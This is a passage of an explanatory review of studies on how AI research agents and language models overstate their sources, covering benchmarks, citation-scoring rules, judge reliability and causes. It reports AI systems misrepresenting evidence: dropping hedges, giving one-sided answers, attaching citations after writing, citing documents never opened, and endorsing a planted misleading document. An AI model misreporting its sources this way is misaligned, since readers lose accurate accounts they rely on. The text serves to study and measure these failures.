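One of their test questions is whether image tokens or diffusion looks more promising for models that handle both text and images. A model that uses image tokens turns a picture into units from a fixed vocabulary and predicts them one after another, as it does with words. A diffusion model, such as the image generator Stable Diffusion, starts from random noise and removes it step by step until a picture remains.

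OpenAI's GPT Luna 5.6 wrote a report which concluded that image tokens appear more promising than an architecture centered on Stable Diffusion, at least as a route to a single general-purpose model. SmoothScore handles such a report in five steps:

1. **Extract the conclusions.** A language model picks out the report's main conclusions, usually four to eight of them. It has to keep the original wording, including any hedges and conditions.
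2. **Gather evidence.** Two agents read every document that the report cites. The "support agent" found that human raters preferred Emu3, an image-token model, to SDXL, a version of Stable Diffusion. The "skeptic agent" looks for anything that contradicts or limits the conclusion. It found a table in the Emu3 paper itself where Emu3 scores below SDXL on GenEval, an automated test of whether pictures match their prompts.
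3. **Form aspects.** A model sorts the relevant content of the documents into a few topics, called aspects. One aspect here is how the two approaches compare in performance and efficiency. Another is how well they fit the way language models scale.
4. **Assign the evidence.** Each finding goes under the aspect it concerns, whichever side it favors, so the two Emu3 results end up next to each other.
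5. **Score the conclusion.** An LLM judge reads the sorted evidence and decides how much the conclusion would have to change to be faithful to it.

The judge's scale runs from 1 to 5:

| Score | Change needed |
|---|---|
| 1 | None |
| 2 | Add a caveat, which leaves the main point as it was |
| 3 | Change the scope, certainty or comparison, but keep the direction |
| 4 | Narrow the conclusion substantially, or present the evidence as mixed |
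| 5 | Replace the conclusion |

Luna's conclusion scored 4 because it ranks image tokens above diffusion. The cited documents show that image tokens work and are improving quickly, but several also show diffusion models or hybrids scaling better and needing less computation. Most of Luna's individual points probably had good support, and the conclusion included a hedge ("appears") and a condition (the general-purpose model), so few readers would think it careless. Under the judge's instructions, a rival's success doesn't refute a claim that an approach is promising, but it does bear on a claim that the approach is the better option. If Luna had only called image tokens promising, the conclusion would probably have scored 1 or 2.

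The judge also isn't supposed to count findings for and against. Another report predicted that reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, would become "a mainstream component" of training models to reason. The agents found 61 pieces of evidence for this and 77 against, yet the score was only 2. Much of the opposing evidence concerned other methods that also work, and reinforcement learning can be mainstream alongside them.

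### Results for seven systems

Singha Roy and colleagues tested two OpenAI models and two Anthropic models with web search, Google's Gemini Deep Research, and two smaller open agents, DR Tulu and QUEST. The 125 questions came from four existing sets. These are the percentages of main conclusions that scored 3 or more, which the researchers consider materially smoothed:

| System | ResearcherBench (65 questions) | ScholarQA-CS2 (25) | DeepResearch Bench II (18) | ResearchRubrics (17) |
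|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT Sol 5.6 | 27.4 | 24.8 | 25.2 | 25.0 |
| GPT Luna 5.6 | 28.9 | 31.6 | 22.7 | 23.4 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 51.5 | 44.7 | 51.9 | 54.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 59.5 | 46.1 | 54.2 | 58.2 |
| QUEST | 55.2 | 64.1 | 68.4 | 73.0 |
| DR Tulu | 61.3 | 68.5 | 58.8 | 61.6 |
| Gemini Deep Research | 93.4 | 90.2 | 85.0 | 92.0 |

The reports have roughly seven main conclusions each. On ResearcherBench, a set of questions about current AI research, that works out to about two smoothed conclusions in a typical Sol report and six in a typical Gemini report.

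Most of the smoothed conclusions scored 3, meaning they point in the right direction but omit something important. Gemini's 93.4% therefore doesn't mean that nearly all its conclusions were wrong. Scores of 4 and 5 distinguish the systems more clearly, making up 2.3% of Sol's conclusions on ResearcherBench, 3.6% of Opus 5.5's, 11.6% of QUEST's and 35.3% of Gemini's.

These rates are far higher than the 6% of claims that overstated their quotations in the clinical test by Zhang and colleagues. But that figure covers every checkable sentence, while SmoothScore covers only a report's main conclusions, which are the most likely to go beyond any one source. Singha Roy and colleagues also used only open-ended questions that require combining many documents. Such questions leave much more room for smoothing than a request to look up a date or a dose.

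The ranking deserves some caution too. The judge, GPT-5, is made by the same company as the two best systems, although a human annotator and judges from two other companies ranked Luna, DR Tulu and Gemini in the same order. SmoothScore also tests a conclusion only against documents that the report cites, so an agent that ignored all the papers that contradicted its conclusion would leave the skeptic agent with little to find and would score better than it should.

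### Do longer reports smooth more?

Gemini writes the longest reports and draws on the most documents, which makes length look like an obvious explanation. The other systems don't fit it well. These are figures for ResearcherBench:

| System | Median words per report | Documents per report | Conclusions scoring 3 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT Sol 5.6 | 1,710 | 9.9 | 27.4% |
| QUEST | 1,332 | 9.8 | 55.2% |
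| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1,328 | 18.8 | 51.5% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 4,860 | 39.2 | 93.4% |

QUEST used as many documents as Sol and wrote less, but it smoothed twice as often.

Across the 28 combinations of system and question set, average smoothing scores were higher where reports cited more documents (a rank correlation of 0.37, on a scale from −1 to 1) and where the conclusions were longer (0.43). But among reports by the same system on the same question set, these correlations were close to zero (0.03 and 0.02), and the correlation with the number of documents ranged from 0.27 for Sol to −0.19 for DR Tulu. Within systems, only report length correlated fairly consistently with smoothing, and it did so weakly (0.12).

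So the systems that cite more also tend to smooth more, but probably for other reasons. Asking the same agent for a shorter report or fewer sources would probably change little. The near-zero correlation for documents also suggests that a report doesn't score worse just because the skeptic agent has more to read. A long list of citations is weak evidence of how much an agent has read, since Luna opened only 19% of the documents it cited on ResearcherBench.

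### Three recurring patterns

Singha Roy and colleagues describe three patterns that recur across the systems.

In **unsupported composition**, an agent joins separate findings into a conclusion that none of the sources tested. In one report, an agent listed three ways to reduce the computation a large model needs: discarding duplicate input, using only part of the network for each piece of input, and stopping early when further computation isn't needed. It wrote that together they "ensure" that enormous models can run without a corresponding jump in response time, a claim that scored 3. The cited documents show that each technique can save computation in some settings, but none of the documents tests all three together. Each technique also has its own overhead, so the savings may not add up.

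In **scope expansion**, a report presents a result from one setup as a general rule. In a report comparing reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from example answers, Claude Sonnet 5 concluded that reinforcement learning generalizes to new kinds of task while fine-tuning tends to memorize its training data. Some experiments give solid evidence for this. But other documents cited in the report show that fine-tuned models can also generalize well, sometimes better than models trained with reinforcement learning. They also show that the advantage of reinforcement learning depends on the reward, the starting model and the amount of computation. This claim scored 4.

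**Premature closure** is wording that presents an open problem as settled. One report discussed a method for training a shared model across institutions such as hospitals without pooling their records. It claimed that the method "fundamentally resolves" the problem of differences between the institutions' data while "strictly preserving" privacy, and this claim scored 5. According to the evidence, the method reduces both problems but eliminates neither. Performance still drops as the data become more different, and attacks on privacy remain possible.

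Scope expansion and premature closure resemble the widened groups and lost hedges that occur with a single source. Unsupported composition is different because it usually requires at least two findings. It is also the hardest of the three to catch by checking citations one at a time, because each finding in the sentence can have an accurate quotation even though nothing supports the step from the separate findings to the combined result.

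### Questions that ask for a winner

The wording of a question also seems to matter. The image-token question asks which approach "appears more promising and why", and another asks the same about reinforcement learning and distillation, where one model learns from another's output. Singha Roy and colleagues observe that such questions presuppose a choice, and that agents drop important qualifications to justify their choice. They saw similar problems when agents were asked for an overview of a topic and merged several results into one or generalized from a single finding. These observations come from reading examples. The researchers don't report separate smoothing rates for comparative questions, so the size of the effect is unknown.

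*DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) provides more systematic evidence about questions that already lean toward one answer. Its test included 168 debate questions, such as "Why can alternative energy effectively not replace fossil fuels?" An LLM judge sorted the statements in each answer by whether they agreed with the question's slant, disagreed with it or were neutral. An answer counted as one-sided unless it had at least one statement on each side.

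By this measure, GPT-5 Deep Research gave one-sided answers to 54.7% of the debate questions, Perplexity's and You.com's deep research modes to 63.1% each, Gemini Deep Research to 80.1% and Copilot's Think Deeper mode to 94.8%. More sources didn't obviously help. You.com's agent listed 57 per answer on average and Perplexity's fewer than 8, yet their rates were the same. Accurate citations didn't prevent one-sided answers either. GPT-5 Deep Research had the highest citation accuracy of these agents but still gave one-sided answers to more than half the questions.

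Narayanan Venkit and colleagues also asked GPT-5 Deep Research why we should ban bottled water and, separately, why we should not. The first report mostly supported a ban. The second cited evidence that bottled water has the smallest environmental footprint of any packaged drink, and that a ban at one university increased plastic waste because students bought other drinks instead. A reader who saw only one report would get a well-referenced case for whichever view the question implied.

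Some of the one-sided answers simply do what the user asked. A person who asks for reasons to ban bottled water may want only those reasons, perhaps to prepare for a debate, and an answer that supplies them isn't necessarily misleading. On the other hand, the measure is lenient, since it counts a long report as balanced if even one sentence presents an opposing view. The results also date from August 2025, and the products have changed since.

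Fewer than 20% of the deep research answers were both one-sided and written in the most confident language, and none of Copilot's were. An answer can therefore hedge its statements and still leave out everything on the other side, an omission that can't be detected by counting words like "may" and "suggests".

### Counting documents for and against

A simpler way to find overstated conclusions is to check whether the sources disagree. *ConflictScore* (Liu, Halfaker and colleagues, 2026) breaks an answer into small claims and has a language model check each claim against each document separately, to judge whether the document supports the claim, contradicts it or is irrelevant. A claim counts as conflicted if at least one document supports it and another contradicts it.

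The ConflictScore paper gives the example of the question "Should we all get vaccinated?" The search service Perplexity answered that vaccination "is strongly recommended" for everyone. Two of the documents it retrieved support this, and two contradict it by describing exceptions such as severe allergies. Older methods that pool all the documents would pass the claim because at least one source supports it, while ConflictScore marks it as conflicted. All four documents would support an answer that recommended vaccination in general and mentioned the exceptions, since ConflictScore accepts partial support.

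ConflictScore gives two numbers. The first is the share of claims that are conflicted. The second measures how lopsided the disagreement is. If $D^+$ is the set of documents that support a claim and $D^-$ the set that contradict it, the claim's ratio is

$$\frac{|D^-|}{|D^+| + |D^-|}$$

and the score is the average over all claims. The vaccination claim has a ratio of 2/4, or 0.5.

Liu and colleagues had three models write three-paragraph reports on 100 topics from web passages that contradicted each other. About half of the claims were conflicted (51% for GPT-5.4-mini, 53% for GPT-5.4-nano and 54% for Qwen3-32B). Telling the models to hedge and acknowledge disagreement lowered these figures by at most two percentage points, and more detailed rules raised Qwen3's to 56%. The average conflict ratios were much lower, between 0.14 and 0.19, which implies that even the conflicted claims usually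 had more documents for them than against them and that the models mostly sided with the majority.

These figures probably exaggerate the problem. If a report states that one source found a benefit and another found none, the method may split the sentence into two claims and mark both as conflicted, even though the report described the disagreement correctly. Liu and colleagues suspect that the detailed rules didn't help because they encouraged models to write such sentences.

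ConflictScore also misses some smoothing. Singha Roy and colleagues point out that every cited document can support a claim that still leaves out important information. The claim about three cost-saving techniques is a likely example. Each document supports part of it, and perhaps none contradicts it, because nobody had tested the combination. SmoothScore can flag that claim because its judge assesses what the evidence establishes as a whole. However, this assessment is more subjective than ConflictScore's individual labels, which are easier to check.

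Neither method does much to check whether a source is reliable. ConflictScore gives a conspiracy website the same weight as a medical journal, and SmoothScore's judge may use only signs of quality in the extracted text. This matters because agents are easy to mislead. In *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) added one credible-looking document with a false conclusion to the material that agents found. The average share of reports endorsing that conclusion rose from 0% to 54.7%. Such a report could still represent the misleading document accurately.

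### Comparisons with expert reviews

In medicine, systematic reviews by Cochrane, an international network of researchers, provide a standard outside the cited documents. In these reviews, experts gather the studies on a question, judge their quality and state how certain the overall result is.

Polzak, Lozano and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?*, took 284 findings from 100 systematic reviews and gave 24 language models the same studies that the reviewers had used. The possible answers were that a treatment made an outcome higher, lower or no different, that its effect was uncertain, or that the data were insufficient. The best model, DeepSeek V3, matched the reviewers 62.4% of the time. Accuracy fell when fewer of the individual studies agreed with the review's conclusion or when the reviewers had rated the evidence as less certain.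 None of the models showed the reviewers' skepticism toward weak studies. The models are all old by now, but the design is informative because they were given the right studies, so a bad search can't explain their errors.

Newer agents have a similar problem. *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (Jung, Diniz and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models and agents on 268 questions from recent Cochrane reviews. Depending on the system, between 44.8% and 84.0% of the answers contained at least one statement that contradicted the review. Three products that doctors and the public already use could have found the reviews online, but 50.8% (OpenEvidence), 56.3% (Google AI Overview) and 59% (Google AI Mode) of their answers still contradicted them.

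A contradiction isn't always an overstatement, since an answer can also be too pessimistic about a treatment. But when Jung and colleagues read 20 logs of agents at work, they found errors in combining the evidence in 18 and errors in finding or choosing sources in 6. The errors included overstating evidence that was "very uncertain" and giving effect sizes that appeared in none of the retrieved sources. The sample is small, but it suggests that many of these agents found usable evidence and then drew the wrong conclusion from it.

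## How should partial support be counted, and can automatic judges see it?

A quotation often supports most but not all of a claim, and researchers have to decide how much credit to give it. Their decision can change the same model's score from under 40% to almost 100%.

### Four ways to score the same answers

Suppose a judge has read $N$ claims with their evidence and found full support for $F$ of them and partial support for $P$. A graded score then has the form

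$$\text{score} = \frac{F + wP}{N}$$

where $w$ is the credit for partial support. Strict scoring gives none ($w = 0$), lenient scoring gives full credit ($w = 1$), and half credit is in between ($w = 0.5$).

In the clinical test by Zhang and colleagues, claude-opus-5 had 645 claims with a genuine quotation. The judge found full support for 244 and partial support for 399. The three scores are:

- Strict: 244 / 645 = 37.8%
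- Half credit: (244 + 199.5) / 645 = 68.8%
- Lenient: (244 + 399) / 645 = 99.7%

Here are the same calculations for four models:

| Model | Full | Partial | Neither | Strict | Half credit | Lenient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.4 | 405 | 122 | 0 | 76.9% | 88.4% | 100.0% |
| gemini-3.8-flash | 450 | 161 | 1 | 73.5% | 86.7% | 99.8% |
| claude-haiku-4.5 | 86 | 76 | 33 | 44.1% | 63.6% | 83.1% |
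| claude-opus-5 | 244 | 399 | 2 | 37.8% | 68.8% | 99.7% |

The gap between gpt-5.4 and claude-opus-5 is 39 percentage points with strict scoring, 20 with half credit and 0.3 with lenient scoring. Lenient scoring hardly separates the better models. Ten of the fourteen models score at least 99% with it, although their strict scores range from 34% to 79%.

The scoring rule can also change the ranking. Claude-haiku-4.5 beats claude-opus-5 under strict scoring but loses under the other two rules, because its quotations more often support no part of the claim. The order flips once partial support earns more than about 27% credit.

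Giving half credit for partial support always produces a score exactly midway between the strict and lenient scores, so it adds no information to them. It is also ambiguous on its own, because a report scores 50% if half its claims have full support and half have none, but also if every claim has partial support. In the second case, the only problem may be that the report quotes too little.

The fourth rule is a yes/no verdict with no category for partial support, so the wording of the judge's prompt determines whether partly supported claims pass. The judge in *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* fails passages whose facts are missing from the page, which is close to strict scoring. ConflictScore's judge accepts partial support, which is lenient scoring. Both produce a percentage of "supported" claims.

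Another option is to split each claim into its points and score them separately. The aspirin claim recommends counseling about low-dose aspirin and gives a dose, a starting time and a purpose. Its quotation supports all of these except the starting time, so it would score 3/4. But someone who treated "low-dose aspirin 81 mg daily" as a single point would score it 2/3. Splitting is more informative than a flat half credit, but the score depends on how the scorer divides the claim.

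None of these rules weights missing points by importance either, so an unsupported dose counts against a claim no more than an unsupported remark about lifestyle.

Strict scoring suits a reader who will see only the quotation, while lenient scoring helps find citations unrelated to their claims. Publishing the three counts would be better than choosing one rule, since anyone could then calculate the score they need.

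### What "citation accuracy" can hide

Narayanan Venkit and colleagues define citation accuracy as the share of citations whose source supports the statement they follow. They build a grid with a row for each statement and a column for each source, and mark each cell where the source supports the statement. In their example, four of an answer's seven citations point to marked cells, so its citation accuracy is 4/7.

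Each cell in the grid is a yes or a no, but their judge has to decide whether the source supports the statement fully, partially or not at all. They don't specify whether a partial verdict counts as a yes or a no, so GPT-5 Deep Research's citation accuracy of 79.1% could be a strict score or a lenient one.

They also label citation accuracy of 90% or more "acceptable", 50–90% "borderline" and anything lower "problematic". Under these bands, claude-opus-5's score in the clinical test would be problematic with strict scoring, borderline with half credit and acceptable with lenient scoring. The ambiguity probably matters less for their own results, because their judge can look for each point anywhere on the web page.

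SourceCheckup (2025), an audit of the web sources that models cite for medical questions, found that half or more of the responses were not fully supported, according to Zhang and colleagues. That figure isn't directly comparable to gpt-5.4's strict score of 76.9%, because SourceCheckup's figure is for whole responses and the strict score is for single claims. If an answer makes three claims and each independently has a 76.9% chance of full support, all three will be fully supported only 45% of the time, so 55% of such answers would not be fully supported.

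### A training reward that accepts "some key points"

Scoring rules have more influence when developers train models on them. Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *DeepRubric*, trained an 8-billion-parameter research agent using reinforcement learning with a reward that depends partly on citations. A language model judges each claim in a report twice.

The first judgment, called recall, gives 1 point for full support, 0.5 for partial support and 0 for none. The prompt defines full support as "most information in the statement" being supported, and partial support as more than half of the content being supported while a small portion is missing or contradicts the source. These definitions overlap, and they are much looser than those in the clinical test, where a single contradicted point makes the whole verdict "contradicted". Under the recall definitions, the aspirin claim might well count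 as fully supported. So might a claim that changes "may reduce" to "reduces", since it keeps most of the information.

The second judgment, called precision, is a yes or a no. The source text passes if "some key points of the statement are supported by or extracted from the snippet". Any source that earns partial support for recall should therefore pass. The precision test can catch irrelevant citations, but not a detail that the statement adds to its source.

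The claim's score is the harmonic mean of the two, an average that stays close to the lower number:

| Claim | Recall | Precision | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cited, full support | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Cited, partial support | 0.5 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Cited, no support | 0 | 0 or 1 | 0 |
| Uncited, needs a citation | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Uncited, needs no citation | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Half credit for recall thus becomes two-thirds credit for the claim.

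The average of these scores makes up 60% of the citation reward, which makes up 20% of the total reward, so the claim scores account for 12% of the total. An agent that improved every claim in a report from partial to full support would gain 0.33 × 0.12, or about 0.04. Half of the total reward depends on a rubric, a list of things the report should contain. If the rubric has ten equally weighted items, covering one more adds 0.05, which is more than the agent would gain from improving all its existing claims.

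The last row of the table may matter even more for overstated conclusions, because the prompt requires no citation for a summary that follows already cited claims. A sentence that sums up several findings too strongly could therefore earn full marks without being compared with the sources, unless the judge treats it as a new factual claim.

This arithmetic covers only the reward and doesn't show how the trained model behaves. The reward discourages irrelevant citations, since moving every claim from no support to partial support raises it by 0.08. The training method also compares several reports on the same question, so a difference of 0.04 can still decide which report it favors when they are otherwise equal. But the reward only weakly encourages complete support. Zhu and colleagues adapted the citation reward from DR Tulu, one of the agents that smoothed most of its main conclusions in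 the test by Singha Roy and colleagues. That doesn't show that the reward caused the smoothing.

### Kappa and alpha

All of these scores depend on verdicts from a language model. Researchers usually test such a judge by having people label some of the same cases and measuring how often its verdicts match their labels.

The percentage of matching labels can be misleading. If two raters each call 90% of claims supported and choose which ones at random, they will still agree on 82% of them. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

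$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed rate of agreement and $p_e$ is the rate expected by chance, given how often each rater uses each label. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance.

Zhang and colleagues had two people label 70 claims paired with their quotations. The automatic judge had rated 30 of these fully supported, 30 partially supported and 10 neither. The first annotator agreed with the judge on 64, or 91.4%. Agreement expected by chance was 39.6%, so kappa is (0.914 − 0.396) / (1 − 0.396), or 0.858. The second annotator's kappa with the judge was 0.810, and the annotators' kappa with each other was 0.853. The judge agreed with the annotators about as well as they agreed with each other.

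Krippendorff's alpha has a similar scale but starts from disagreement:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

$D_o$ is the observed disagreement and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected by chance. Alpha works with any number of raters, even if some of them skip items, and it can give small disagreements less weight than large ones.

### The clinical judge is slightly too strict

Whenever the annotators in the clinical test disagreed with the judge, they gave the claim more credit. Both confirmed all 30 of the judge's "fully supported" verdicts. Of the 30 claims that the judge called partially supported, the first annotator considered 4 fully supported and the second considered 5. Both also gave more credit to a few of the remaining 10 claims. This makes sense because the judge is instructed in its prompt to choose the verdict that gives less credit when it can't decide.

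The published strict scores may therefore be somewhat too low. If 4 or 5 in every 30 partial verdicts should have been full, claude-opus-5's strict score would rise from 37.8% to about 46–48% and gpt-5.4's from 76.9% to about 80–81%, shrinking the gap between them from 39 points to about 33. This correction is rough because it is based on only 30 partial verdicts, drawn from all the models together. The two annotators couldn't see the judge's labels, but both had helped write the paper and knew the scoring rules well, so outsiders would probably agree with each other less.

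### Replacing the judge

The choice of judge can matter more than this correction. Zhang and colleagues had two other models grade all 7,049 claims with genuine quotations. These are the strict scores:

| Judge | gpt-5.4 | gemini-3.8-flash | claude-opus-5 | All fourteen models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| deepseek-v4-flash (main judge) | 76.9% | 73.5% | 37.8% | 55.4% |
| gpt-5-mini | 76.3% | 67.6% | 38.9% | 53.0% |
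| grok-4.3 | 64.1% | 53.6% | 29.6% | 43.3% |

Grok-4.3 rated 593 claims as entirely unsupported, compared with 118 for the main judge, so changing the judge affects lenient scores too. Its agreement with the main judge is also lower than gpt-5-mini's (kappa of 0.647 versus 0.788).

The ranking is more stable than the scores. All three judges ranked gpt-5-mini, gpt-5.4 and deepseek-v4-pro as the top three, in that order, and kimi-k3 last. The researchers found no sign that the main judge favored its own answers or those of the other DeepSeek model. It is therefore fairly safe to compare models graded by the same judge, but usually not to compare scores from different papers. All three judges ran with little or no reasoning, and more reasoning might change their scores.

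The labels for types of shortfall are less well supported than the three verdicts, because the annotators checked only the verdicts. The main judge labeled 420 claims as overstatements, gpt-5-mini labeled 379 and grok-4.3 labeled 298. The judges differ more on individual types, such as widened scope, where they found 115, 166 and 71 cases, respectively. Even where their totals are close, they may not have flagged the same claims.

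### Rare errors are hard to count

A judge that is usually right can still give a very wrong estimate of how common a rare error is. Suppose 6% of claims are overstated and a judge is right 80% of the time about both overstated and sound claims. Out of 1,000 claims, it will correctly flag 48 of the 60 overstated ones and wrongly flag 188 of the 940 sound ones. The measured rate will be about 24%, and only about a fifth of the flagged claims will be overstated.

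*Cross-Lingual LLM-Judge Transfer via Evaluation Decomposition* (Sheth, Jonke and colleagues, 2026) tested yes/no judgments of whether answers in German, French, Spanish and Hindi were faithful to their evidence. Qwen-235B's balanced accuracy averaged 76.7% when it gave only a verdict, 74.9% when it reasoned step by step first, and 67.0% when several copies of it debated. Balanced accuracy is the average of a judge's accuracy on faithful answers and its accuracy on unfaithful ones, so guessing scores 50%.

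Breaking the question into parts worked best. In Sheth and colleagues' method, the model scores an answer from 1 to 10 on specific questions about matters such as consistency and attribution, and a small network trained on English examples turns the scores into a verdict. This raised the average to 81.6%. The clinical judge is probably much more accurate than any of these, since it worked in English with short quotations, but its check didn't separately measure accuracy on overstatements.

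### Smoothing and certainty are harder to judge

People agree less when judging how far a conclusion goes beyond a whole set of documents. Singha Roy and colleagues had two annotators score 73 conclusions on the five-point smoothing scale. The annotators gave the same score 58% of the time and were within one point of each other 96% of the time. The automatic judge matched the first annotator exactly on 56% of the conclusions and was within one point on 93%.

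The annotators agreed with a kappa of 0.62 on whether a conclusion scored at least 3, the threshold for material smoothing. The first annotator gave a score of 3 or more to 62% of the conclusions that the judge scored that high. The judge flagged 51.5% of Claude Opus 5.5's conclusions on ResearcherBench, but by that annotator's standard the rate might be closer to 32%, plus any smoothed conclusions that the judge missed. The smoothing rates are therefore much less certain than the ranking of the systems.

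Readers agree even less about how certain a text sounds. Belem and colleagues recruited 138 people online to choose the more certain-sounding text in pairs drawn from a set of 240. After they excluded 9 people in quality checks, alpha among the other 129 was only about 0.25. One reader may take "our results show" as stronger than "we found", while another sees no difference.

The question can still be meaningful when individuals agree little, because an average over many readers can be fairly stable. The researchers therefore compared each person's answers with the average of the others', using a rank correlation that runs from −1 to 1. The typical person scored 0.34 and the LLM judge 0.47, so the judge was closer to the average reader but still not a very precise guide.

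Here are the human checks side by side:

| What the raters judged | Raters | Items | Agreement between people | Agreement of judge with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support from quotations (Zhang and colleagues) | 2 | 70 | κ = 0.85 | κ = 0.86 and 0.81 |
| Support from web pages (Narayanan Venkit and colleagues) | 2 | 100 | not given | correlation 0.62 |
| Smoothing (Singha Roy and colleagues) | 2 | 73 | 58% exact | 56% exact |
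| Certainty (Belem and colleagues) | 129 | 240 | α ≈ 0.25 | correlation 0.47 with the average |

These numbers aren't on a common scale. An exact match is harder with five options than with three, and a correlation can be high even if one rater is always harsher than the other. The raters also ranged from authors who knew the rules to strangers recruited online. Even so, the order seems believable, because whether a quotation mentions a starting time is close to a question of fact, while how certain a sentence sounds depends partly on the reader.

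Narayanan Venkit and colleagues needed about 80,000 verdicts, too many for people to make, so they relied on a language model. Their check of the model found a correlation of 0.62, which they call moderate, and they list their reliance on it as a limitation.

### Scoring the degree of exaggeration

None of the support rules separates a slight overstatement from a gross one. *RIGOURATE* describes a system that tries to. It takes claims from the abstracts and introductions of machine-learning papers, finds the relevant evidence in the rest of each paper, and scores each claim from 0 (well stated) to 1 (clearly overstated).

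One example varied the claim while keeping the evidence fixed. The paper studied embeddings, the lists of numbers a model uses to represent text, and found that they tend to move toward the origin (the zero point) during training. A version claiming to "formally prove" that embeddings converge there scored 0.85, because the evidence consists of measurements and plots. A version that described a "consistent inward movement" and claimed that this clarified under-represented regions scored 0.6. A plainer statement that the embeddings are directed toward the origin scored 0.2. A version that began "our observations suggest" and called the movement one of several dynamics scored 0.1. The clinical judge might have given the first two versions the same label.

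The scores used to train and test the system came mostly from other language models. Eight of them rated more than 10,000 claims, first from the paper alone and then with each of its peer reviews. Adding a review raised the score by 0.028 on average. In the test set, each claim's score is the average of all its ratings, so a 0.5 could mean that every rater scored the exaggeration as moderate, or that half scored it as serious and half as absent.

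Two human experts also rated 30 claims, and alpha between their ratings and the automated ones was 0.62. This agreement is encouraging, but the sample is small.

The best trained model's scores differed from the reference scores by 0.153 on average. A difference that large could easily reverse the order of the two mildest versions in the example, but it would rarely confuse either of them with "formally prove". A tool like this could help an editor find the worst claims in a long report. It isn't precise enough to settle close cases, and its training on machine-learning papers may not carry over to medicine.

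## Why do models write more than the evidence says?

Additions and overstatements may have different causes. When a model adds a starting time for aspirin, the detail probably came from another source or the model's training data, but when it changes "may" to "does", it is altering wording it was given. Researchers have proposed at least six explanations, and most of them fit one kind of error better than the other.

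The best way to test a cause is to change it and see whether the claims change too. Researchers have done this for some of the explanations but not all:

| Explanation | Has anyone changed the suspected cause? |
|---|---|
| The model writes first and quotes afterward | Partly: researchers changed the request for quotations, but not the order |
| The agent never read the qualifications | Yes: researchers supplied the full documents |
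| Qualifications get lost between agents | Yes, in one system: researchers removed a step |
| The model copies the conventions of a genre | Partly: researchers changed the genre they asked for, but not the training |
| Training on human preferences rewards confidence | Not for rewriting or citing |
| The model strengthens what it already believes | No: there is only a correlation |

### Writing first and quoting afterward

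In the clinical test, Zhang and colleagues instructed models to write each claim as a complete sentence, then append its quotation. A model that works this way can write down everything it has read or remembers about a subject, then look for a passage that roughly fits. This would explain why additions are so common and why most of the missing evidence was in text the model already had.

The request for a "SHORT" passage caused part of the problem. When Zhang and colleagues asked instead for a passage that supports every point of the claim, the quotations became 1.27 times as long and strict support rose by 11.3 percentage points on average. The share of claude-opus-5's claims with full support reached 54.0%, up from an average of 41.2% over its three runs with the original prompt, but nearly half still lacked full support. The published results for the new prompt don't separate additions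 from overstatements.

It's less clear whether the order of writing matters. Most of the models ran with a high reasoning setting, and the prompt required them to do all their planning in hidden reasoning, so they could have picked their quotations there before writing the answer.

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, tested more directly whether a citation shows which passage a model used. Their method has three steps:

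1. The model answers a question from five passages and ends each sentence with one citation.
2. The researchers copy four consecutive words from one of its sentences and append them to a passage that the sentence didn't cite.
3. The model answers again, and the researchers check whether the citation has moved to the altered passage.

In one case the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight*, and cited the article on Ledger. The researchers then added "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman television episode. The model gave the same answer but cited the plot summary, although the article on Ledger was still available.

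The model was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which is much smaller than the leading models. Its citation moved for 9–15% of claims on three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, and for 2.9% on a set based on other web pages. The two runs would have been identical without the added words, so the words must have caused the change. Citations moved for 2–11% of claims even when the altered passage came from a different question. Without added words, the models tested cited such a passage in only 0.2% of cases.

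These percentages probably understate how often the model writes first and cites afterward, because a model that does this but then finds the right passage would pass the test. But the test measures only the choice of passage, not whether the passage covers every detail of the claim. It shows that a model can add a citation after writing the claim, which makes the explanation for short quotations more plausible but doesn't prove it.

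### Choosing the quotation first

If models choose quotations to fit finished claims, an obvious remedy is to choose the quotations first and then write the claims. Zhang and colleagues mention two earlier systems that tied text to specific evidence. DeepMind's GopherCite (Menick and colleagues, 2022) gave an answer and then backed it with a verified quotation. *Attribute First, then Generate* (Slobodkin and colleagues, 2024) selected the relevant passages before writing each sentence.

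*REFACT* (2026), a recent example of the second approach, prompts a model to copy out evidence before each claim in its reasoning. The model must then continue the same sentence with a phrase such as "which tells me" or "this confirms" and state its conclusion.

This order prevents a model from searching for a quotation to attach to a claim it has already written. It also puts the exact wording, including any hedge, right before the claim. But a model could still copy the USPSTF's statement that some pregnant people "may also benefit" from aspirin and continue with "this confirms that aspirin prevents preeclampsia". The phrase "this confirms that" might even encourage a firmer claim than the quotation supports. The order also doesn't help when the limit is in another part of the source, as with the letter about addiction in hospital patients.

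Command R+, an older model, predicts which documents it should cite before it writes an answer, first without citations and then with them. This didn't prevent misplaced citations. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* describes the first version of the test with added words, in which the model sometimes cited documents merely because they contained those words. That test had no comparison without the added words, so its rates are less reliable than Khan and Bhuyan's.

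Forcing a model to quote accurately doesn't solve the problem of overstated claims. In one version of the system in *Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation*, software restricts the model's choice of words so that every quotation must match the source. With the small model Qwen3-8B, the score for finding the right passage in one set of questions rose from 12.8 to 55.1 out of 100, but the quotations became less similar in meaning to the claims on all three sets. With Gemma-3-12B, similarity rose on two sets and fell slightly on the third. Similarity is a crude measure of support, since "reduces strokes" and "may reduce strokes" are very similar.

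This system still wrote each claim before its quotation. None of these studies tested the order directly, by giving the same model the same sources and questions, varying only whether the claim or the quotation came first, and counting additions and overstatements separately. Quoting first seems more likely to reduce additions than overstatements, because the model would write the claim with the quotation already in its context and could leave out details the quotation lacks.

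### Pages the agent never opened

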